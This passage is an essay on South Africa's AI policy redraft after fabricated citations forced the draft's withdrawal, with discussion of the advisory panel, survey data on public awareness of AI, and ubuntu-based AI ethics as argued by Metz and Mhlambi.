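News24 journalists checked the reference list and found that at least six of its 67 entries were fictitious. Some named journals that don't exist. Others credited real journals with articles they had never published, as editors at three of them (*AI & Society*, the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* and the *South African Journal of Philosophy*) confirmed. The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April. He said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI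 Policy*, 2026).

He was right not to treat this as a technical slip. If a policy cites research that nobody carried out, readers can't tell which of its positions rest on evidence and which are only a drafter's preferences. Judging by the journals involved, some of the invented literature was probably in philosophy and ethics, fields in which South African universities have people who could have spotted the problem quickly.

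The episode is useful evidence in the argument over voluntary standards. Everyone involved presumably agreed that references should be real, yet the department's own checks failed. Malatsi later admitted that "we didn't interrogate the bibliography" (Whitehead, 2026). Outsiders were able to catch the error because the government had to publish the draft for comment. By late May the department had suspended two officials and was enforcing an internal policy on responsible AI use, but ITWeb reported that Parliament's oversight committee was still not satisfied with the department's explanation.

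### The panel that advises on the redraft

In May 2026 Malatsi appointed seven experts to review the policy. Mzekandaba (2026), in *Government sets target for ‘revised’ AI policy*, lists them:

| Member | Position |
|---|---|
| Benjamin Rosman (chair) | Professor of computer science, University of the Witwatersrand (Wits) |
| Vukosi Marivate | Director of AfriDSAI, University of Pretoria |
| Alison Gillwald | Research ICT Africa and UCT |
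| Heather Irvine | Co-head of the technology sector at the law firm Bowmans |
| Tshepo Feela | Commissioner, National Planning Commission |
| Jabu Mtsweni | Head of the information and cyber security centre, CSIR |
| Lufuno Tshikalange | Advocate and specialist in technology law |

Three of the seven panel members have university posts, but academic ethicists are not well represented. None of the listed positions is in philosophy, and nobody on the panel represents CAIR's ethics group. Rosman, however, has written about AI ethics with the philosopher Mary Carman, in a paper on whether AI research in Africa should adopt a principle of explicability. He also wants labour and civil society to take part in the process, according to Wits University's *Professor Benjamin Rosman leads South Africa’s AI policy panel*, but neither has an obvious representative among the members.

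Officials draft the policy, and the panel advises them. Its members assess the withdrawn draft, say which parts to revise, expand or remove, answer the minister's questions in writing, and give a final opinion on whether the new draft reflects their advice. Rosman told MyBroadband (*Dream team to fix AI policy blunder in South Africa*, 2026) that under the terms of reference the government is "not obligated to do everything we say". The final opinion could still have influence if the department published it, because ministers would then have to explain any advice they had ignored. Mzekandaba's account of the mandate doesn't mention publication.

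One of the panel's tasks is to find real sources to replace the fictitious ones. This could easily go wrong if officials keep a position and the panel then looks for an article to support it, because the references would be genuine but chosen to fit a conclusion already reached. Malatsi defended the draft by telling Parliament that much of its substance "had not been widely contested" before the scandal. But the draft had been open for comment for barely two weeks, and Masie, for one, had contested it.

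The timetable has already slipped. In May the department planned to send the new draft to Cabinet by November 2026 and publish it for comment in January 2027. By September Malatsi was promising it for March. According to *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026), Malatsi intended to get it to Cabinet by the end of the financial year. If the two-month gap between Cabinet and publication holds, the public will not see the draft until about May 2027, and the government will miss its original target of finishing the policy in the 2026/27 financial year.

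### Jobs and accountability

Rosman has become more outspoken about what the policy has to deal with. He told The Citizen (2025) that job losses were already a reality, with companies needing fewer interns and junior staff. Van Rooyen (2026) reported on 26 November, in *AI will cost 'ridiculous numbers of jobs', says AI policy panel chair*, that Rosman expected AI to cost "ridiculous numbers of jobs" and conceded that the policy can't yet fully address this. The withdrawn draft was more hopeful, aiming to use AI to augment human labour and not replace it, according to ITWeb's *South Africa’s draft AI policy puts ‘jobs first’ amid automation shift* (2026).

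A policy can state that aim, but employers will decide whether to replace people, and many of the systems they use will come from abroad. This is one reason Rosman talks so much about local capability. In November 2026 he joined President Cyril Ramaphosa's visit to Silicon Valley and told the delegation that the next two to five years would be among the most consequential ever for technology and society. According to SAnews' *SA urged to build capacity to harness AI opportunities* (2026), he said South Africa need not build everything itself but must decide where depending on others is too risky.

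He has been less specific about accountability. He told the delegation that the country needs institutions and policies to keep increasingly powerful systems under meaningful human oversight. His interview in TechCentral's *Benjamin Rosman on SA's AI policy, jobs and rogue AI* (2026), published on 4 December, also covered who should answer when an AI system goes rogue. Ruttkamp-Bloem was firmer in 2020, when she described accountability as assigning ultimate human responsibility for what a system produces and questioned whether developers should be allowed blanket disclaimers. A redraft that settled whether to allow such disclaimers would turn at least one ethical principle into a rule a court could apply.

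### What "AI safety" means from Africa

Rosman's list of risks includes common AI safety concerns, such as cybercrime and threats to international security, but also the concentration of economic power. Researchers at the University of Cape Town (UCT) and nearby institutions tend to start with economic power. *In post-colonial Africa, the ethical neutrality of AI is pure fantasy* (UCT, 2026) describes "safety", along with innovation and productivity, as one of "the anxieties of the designer and the proprietor". It argues that in Africa such debates are inseparable from the history of colonial extraction, in which technology served as a tool of domination.

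Research ICT Africa's *Beyond fairness* (2026) makes a similar policy argument, that governance frameworks from elsewhere may address certain technical risks but miss questions of development, access and power. For instance, a lending system might pass every foreign reliability test while its profits and data leave the country.

An African agenda for AI safety, in this sense, covers who controls a system and who benefits from it, as well as whether it works as intended. The first two concerns are a reasonable addition, but it would be a mistake to treat them as a replacement for the third, because a system that escapes its operators' control, or helps someone attack a hospital's network, harms people in Cape Town whoever owns it. Ruttkamp-Bloem does not choose between these concerns. She wants Africa in the global conversation partly because of the threat that big technology companies may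 together pose "to all of humanity".

### Who will be able to comment

Public participation is central to Ruttkamp-Bloem's argument and will be part of the policy's next stage, but many South Africans have never heard of AI. *Beyond the hype* (Junck, Maliti and colleagues, 2025) reports on questions about AI in the 2024/25 round of the South African Social Attitudes Survey, which is nationally representative. Fieldworkers interviewed more than 3,000 people over 16 in all nine provinces. According to *One in three South Africans have never heard of AI* (2025), an article by two of the researchers in The Conversation, 37% had never heard of AI and another 36% had heard of it but knew very little. Only 4% had learned about it through formal education and 2% through work.

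Only 27% of respondents knew more than very little about AI, yet nearly 47% thought its effect on society was largely positive, and 40% had no clear view. If the 27% and 47% figures both cover the whole sample, at least about a fifth of respondents were positive about something they barely knew. Politicians should be wary of citing such figures as evidence of public support. Awareness has probably risen since the interviews, but there has been no later round to measure the change.

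The survey also casts some doubt on Ruttkamp-Bloem's claim that people fully adopt a technology only when they trust it. Respondents got most of their information about AI from social media, even though they worried about its privacy risks and harm to children. People evidently use technologies they distrust, at least when the alternatives are poor.

But the interviews support her on participation. Respondents who knew little about the technology still had definite views on how it should be limited. They wanted human oversight, objected to unsupervised AI in care work, and thought that schools should preserve learning from human experience. Fieldworkers went to them and interviewed them in whichever official language each person preferred. A notice in the *Government Gazette* inviting written comments within 60 days is unlikely to reach the same people.

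## Ubuntu as a basis for AI ethics

In their Recommendation, UNESCO's member states replaced "Living in harmony", a phrase that drew partly on ubuntu. How much AI ethics lost by this depends on what ubuntu is, and people use the word for three different things. The Nguni maxim *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, "a person is a person through other persons", is a claim about what a person is. Personhood here comes in degrees, and people gain more of it by living well with others. Philosophers have also built theories of right action on the maxim, and these must explain which acts are wrong and why. Politicians use ubuntu as a slogan for a humane society.

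Ubuntu has lost credibility as a slogan. *Ubuntu*, a collection edited by Leonhard Praeg and Siphokazi Magadla, went to press a year after police shot dead 34 striking mineworkers at Marikana in August 2012. It concludes in its opening pages that the African National Congress could no longer plausibly claim to have founded the new South Africa on an extraordinary humanism. This doesn't refute any theory of right action, because a government can betray a sound principle.

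### Metz: honouring friendly relationships

Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, has probably gone furthest in turning ubuntu into an exact theory. In *Ubuntu as a moral theory and human rights in South Africa*, Metz (2011) asks what lying, kidnapping and breaking promises have in common that makes them wrong. He argues that they fail to respect friendship, or people's capacity for it. A utilitarian would answer instead that they tend to make people's lives worse, and a Kantian that they degrade people's capacity to govern themselves.

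Metz uses "friendship" to mean a relationship that combines identity and solidarity, and he thinks morality calls for both together. People identify with each other when they think of themselves as "we", take pride or feel shame in what the group does, and coordinate their behaviour to reach shared ends. They show solidarity when they help each other out of sympathy and for the other person's sake. Workers and managers may identify with each other but show little solidarity, and an anonymous donor shows solidarity with people without identifying with them.

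Metz also holds that people should honour such relationships rather than produce as many of them as possible. A doctor who killed one healthy patient and gave her organs to three others might leave more friendship in the world, because three people would live to enjoy it. Metz rules this out because honouring friendship means being as friendly as one can, and encouraging friendliness in others, without using very unfriendly means. He accepts coercion only when it is necessary to prevent or correct comparable unfriendliness by the person being coerced.

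Metz bases dignity, and so human rights, on the capacity for friendly relationships rather than on actual relationships, since people have rights even when nobody is friendly to them. A prisoner in solitary confinement, for example, has no communal life but keeps her dignity. Everyone whose capacity is above a certain threshold has equal dignity, including people who misuse that capacity.

### Four objections to maximising utility

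Metz turned to AI in "African Reasons Why AI Should Not Maximize Utility", a chapter of *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* (Okyere-Manu, 2021). He had presented a draft at CAIR's 2019 symposium. His target is the view that designers should program machines to produce the greatest balance of good over bad, counting everyone's welfare equally. He thinks that programmers like this view partly because it looks easy to put into numbers. He has four objections, each with a case:

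1. **Human dignity.** A self-driving car has two badly injured passengers and can reach the hospital in time only by running over a pedestrian. Two lives outweigh one in the utilitarian sum, but killing the pedestrian would violate his right to life.
2. **Group rights.** Foreign powers enslave a small African people to mine minerals, and so many foreigners benefit that total welfare rises. A utilitarian weapons system could side with the enslavers, but a morally justified one would help the people who resist them.
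3. **Family first.** A household robot can save either its owner's mother or a visitor. Metz thinks that it should save the mother by default, even if she is old and sick and the visitor is young and healthy.
4. **Self-sacrifice.** A mother and son are both hungry, and total welfare would be highest if she ate the only portion. Utilitarianism forbids her to give it to him, although this is surely permissible. By the same reasoning, the owner of a care robot should be able to have it rescue her sick child before her.

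The theories differ most clearly over duties to family. A utilitarian choosing between saving their mother and saving a stranger should toss a coin if either choice would do equal good, and save the stranger if that would do slightly more good. On the African view that Metz describes, it would be wrong not to save one's mother. Some people base this duty on blood ties, but he reports that it is now more common to base it on a long or close communal relationship.

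The contrast with Kant is less sharp. Kantians can agree that a person should save their own mother, but they mostly explain duties to particular people through promises or benefits received from a cooperative scheme. Metz suspects that family duties may have another source, but he calls the answer on Kantianism "equivocal" because Kantians already accept what he says about dignity and self-sacrifice.

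Metz expects many readers outside Africa to accept his objections, and he supports the first with a case that the American philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1974. This helps the case against utilitarianism, but it makes it harder to say what ubuntu adds. Family first is the most distinctive of the four objections, but it is difficult to apply to any machine that serves the public. A household robot could favour its owner's family, but it would be corruption for an ambulance dispatch system to favour the relatives of the people who ran it. Metz remarks that officials who use public jobs and money to benefit their families act unjustly.

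### Mhlambi: what AI inherits

Sabelo Mhlambi starts from the claim about persons. He wrote *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020) at Harvard, where he held a fellowship in technology and human rights from 2018 to 2020, according to BU Today's *Can an Ancient African Philosophy Save Us from AI Bias?*. The argument of Mhlambi's paper runs roughly as follows:

1. Western thinkers traditionally held that rationality makes someone a person, and AI developers have relied on this picture.
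2. Europeans used the picture to exclude others. They denied that Africans, indigenous peoples and women were fully rational, and built economic and political systems on that denial.
3. Those systems shape the data from which machines learn. AI therefore reproduces the exclusions, and because machines seem rational, people are less likely to notice.
4. According to ubuntu, people become persons through their relationships with others.
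5. People should therefore judge AI by what it does to relationships. As the Berkman Klein Center's notice of the paper (2020) puts it, the harms of automated decisions are in essence violations of relational personhood.

Mhlambi can easily illustrate the third premise, for instance with sentencing software that wrongly rates African Americans as more likely to reoffend. But the history in the second premise is a weak reason to give up rationality as a standard. The claim that Africans were not rational was false, and one obvious remedy is to apply the standard honestly to everyone. When Mhlambi points out that Western thinkers promoted liberty while defending slavery, he accuses them of inconsistency, which is itself a failure of reason.

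The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premise that relationships make us persons alone. Some relationships are cruel, so anyone judging an AI system has to know which ones deserve protection. According to Wright's summary of the paper (2020), Mhlambi addresses this with three "pillars" of ubuntu: social progress, social harmony and human dignity. Metz's criteria of identity and solidarity are more precise.

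Mhlambi and Metz also disagree about whether a person's moral status depends on their conduct. In Wright's account of Mhlambi, people can lose their personhood by harming the community and later regain it. Metz refuses to let rights depend on merit, because a scoundrel has as much right to life as Nelson Mandela. Metz's version is much safer for anyone writing rules for predictive policing.

### A lender that reads the contact list

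Suppose a lender asks applicants for access to their phone contacts and scores them partly on whether those contacts repay their own loans. This could help people who have no payslip or credit history. It even sounds like ubuntu, because the lender assesses a person through other persons.

Members of a stokvel, a South African savings club, pay into a common pot and take turns drawing from it. They choose each other, know what they are risking and share the benefit, so their relationship has both identity and solidarity. Both are missing when a lender counts a cousin's missed payments against a loan applicant. The lender has no shared project with the cousin, who may not know that his payment record affects her application, and it uses their relationship to protect its own money. This fits Metz's description of exploitation, in which someone subordinates other people instead of cooperating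 with them and acts for his own good instead of theirs.

The worse harm is to relationships. Once applicants learn that the score depends on their contacts, they have a reason to delete the cousin's number and avoid poorer friends. By Mhlambi's standard, that alone would make the system unethical. He also told BU Today that credit scores reproduce racial bias. Scores based on contacts would probably do so even more, because South Africans' social circles are still partly divided by race as a result of apartheid.

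A utilitarian would weigh the strained friendships against the extra loans and might approve. A Kantian would object that the cousin never agreed, but this objection would be much weaker if the lender obtained everyone's consent. Applicants would still have just as much reason to drop the cousin, so a relational theory accounts for a harm that an ethics based on consent tends to miss.

However, the theory may count too many practices as exploitation. Hardly any bank lends out of sympathy, so if a lack of solidarity were enough for exploitation, ordinary banking would be exploitative too. Metz could reply that wrongness comes in degrees on his account, and that a plain loan on fair terms doesn't damage anyone's friendships. A lender could also make its scheme more like the savings club by scoring only contacts who had volunteered to vouch for the applicant and knew what they were risking.

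### Who should get an explanation

A loan applicant can't challenge a lender's score unless she knows how the lender reached it. Under the principle of explicability, people should be able to understand an AI system's decisions, and someone should be answerable for them. Carman and Rosman examined this principle for African AI research in 2021. They were concerned that developers might treat questionable norms as universal, on a continent where outsiders have often imposed their values, but concluded that the principle can contribute to responsible AI that takes account of African interests and values.

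Carman and Rosman therefore accept the principle, but only after examining whether it suits the place. In *Should we trust machines?*, an article for a wider audience, they add that inclusion has to begin with identifying values and defining what counts as ethical AI.

What makes an explanation useful also varies. According to an article from the Carnegie Endowment, where people mostly pay in cash, a credit system's explanations may be irrelevant or incomprehensible to them. The lender case also raises the question of who should get an explanation. Lenders normally explain a refusal to the applicant, but on a relational view the cousin has some claim to know that his payments affected her score. However, telling him would reveal that she had applied for a loan.

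### Vagueness and privacy

The most common complaint about ubuntu is that it is vague. Metz quotes the commentator Eusebius McKaiser, who wrote that its meaning in law "depends on what a judge had for breakfast". Metz replies that precolonial peoples never shared a single understanding of ubuntu, so people today have to choose an interpretation, and that his own is fairly precise. This reply defends his theory well, but the complaint still applies to a policy document that mentions ubuntu without choosing an interpretation.

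Ubuntu is harder to apply to privacy. Van Norren, in *The ethics of artificial intelligence, UNESCO and the African Ubuntu perspective*, finds that ubuntu emphasises openness towards members of one's group over individual privacy, but calls for stronger protection of the group's privacy. Such protection could stop a foreign company from mining a village's data, but it would not help a woman who wants to keep an HIV test result from her relatives.

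In *Strange Bedfellows* (2013), Anthony Oyowe objected more generally that a theory in which communal harmony is the most fundamental value cannot ground individual freedom and rights. Metz replied in the same journal in 2014, defending his derivation of human rights from a communal principle. His theory can partly meet the objection because it requires respect for each individual's capacity for relationships. The relatives therefore may not simply sacrifice the woman's interests to family harmony, and they subordinate her if they force her to reveal the result. But if they sincerely care about her and think of the family as "we", their demand is wrong mostly because she hasn't agreed to it, which is close to the autonomy that Kantians start from.

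Mhlambi has since tried to redefine autonomy. In *Decolonizing AI Ethics*, Mhlambi and Tiribelli (2023) argue that the usual principle of autonomy misses many of the harms AI does, especially to people whom colonisation left vulnerable. They draw on ubuntu and on moral philosophers' work on relational autonomy, the idea that people need supportive relationships and social conditions to run their own lives. This lets them criticise both relatives who pry and a company that collects a village's data.

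### Do people still live this way?

In "The end of ubuntu" (2013), the philosophers Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi argued that political elites promoted ubuntu for their own purposes, and that its ideals suited small, close-knit communities that have largely disappeared from modern South Africa. Metz replied in 2014 that elites' misuse of ubuntu does not discredit it as an ethic, and that it can still guide a modern society. He had made a similar point in 2011, when he applied his theory to land claims, political power and police use of deadly force.

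Matolino and Kwindingwi's evidence is mostly about how South Africans live, while Metz's theory is about how they should live. Marikana is strong evidence that South Africans do not generally treat each other as ubuntu requires, but it was also wrong according to Metz's theory. Matolino and Kwindingwi's objection is stronger against the argument that AI policy should draw on ubuntu because Africans already live by it.

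*Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange, August 2025) surveyed people who studied AI or had a professional interest in it. Most had links with two workshops on trust and AI, held in Namibia and Ghana in 2023. After excluding nine people who had not grown up in Africa, the researchers had 157 respondents from 25 African countries, 46 of whom worked outside the continent. About 90% had a university degree. The online questionnaire had 36 questions, most with five-point scales, and also asked respondents to describe what trust meant to them.

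Respondents overwhelmingly agreed that people must always consider their families, neighbours and colleagues, because nobody makes it alone. Another statement was that everyone has the right to do whatever they want in life, without considering how their communities might judge them. Here the countries differed:

| Country where respondents grew up | Response to the individualist statement |
|---|---|
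| Namibia | 55% agreed |
| South Africa | 53% agreed |
| Nigeria | 52% disagreed |
| Ethiopia | 60% disagreed |
| Zambia | 83% disagreed |

Some of these groups may have been tiny, since the comparison included countries with as few as five respondents.

Of the 157 respondents, 119 thought that AI would benefit everyone in society. They trusted it less where it would use personal data, as in lending, hiring and policing. Respondents most often described trust with "reliable" and related words, which appeared 34 times. Many also wrote about good intentions, loyalty or having someone's interests at heart. "Fair" and "fairness" appeared only four times, and nobody mentioned bias.

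Of the 111 respondents living in Africa, 76 trusted medical AI, compared with 16 of the 46 living elsewhere. Amugongo and colleagues suggest that people in their native countries may be thinking of a local doctor they have known for years. This would fit a relational view of trust, but the figures combine a local doctor with a national hospital, so they can't show that a personal connection made the difference.

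The study modestly supports the view that many African AI professionals think of trust in relational terms. It had no comparison group from elsewhere, and people in most countries would probably agree that people should consider their family. It also gives little reason to think that South Africans in the field put community before individual freedom, since about half of those surveyed endorsed the individualist statement. The researchers call their work exploratory and want studies in people's home languages.

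### Ubuntu as a buzzword

In September 2025, UCT's EthicsLab took up another complaint, that writers on AI ethics often invoke ubuntu without letting it change their analysis (*Beyond a buzzword*, University of Cape Town, 2025). One way to check is to delete the word and see whether the conclusion still stands. For example, Tech Policy Press' *Why Africa Needs an Ubuntu-Inspired AI Framework* calls for AI governance that builds countries' long-term capability instead of deepening their dependence. This is sensible, but it would be just as convincing without ubuntu.

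The EthicsLab finds that ubuntu does change the analysis of consent, autonomy and privacy. In the usual model, an informed individual controls her own data, and her consent makes collecting it legitimate. But data about one person can affect others, so individuals can't fully exercise their data rights alone. In the lender case, for example, the applicant's consent does not settle what happens to her cousin. The EthicsLab adds that other relational frameworks support the same criticism, so it is not unique to ubuntu.

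In a November 2025 talk, Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh, a researcher at the EthicsLab, warned that using ubuntu uncritically risks tokenism, and made the more ambitious proposal of using it to shift power and question systemic inequities (Nyamnjoh, 2025). In the lender's case, this would mean asking who designed the score, who profits from it, and whether the people on the contact list had any say.
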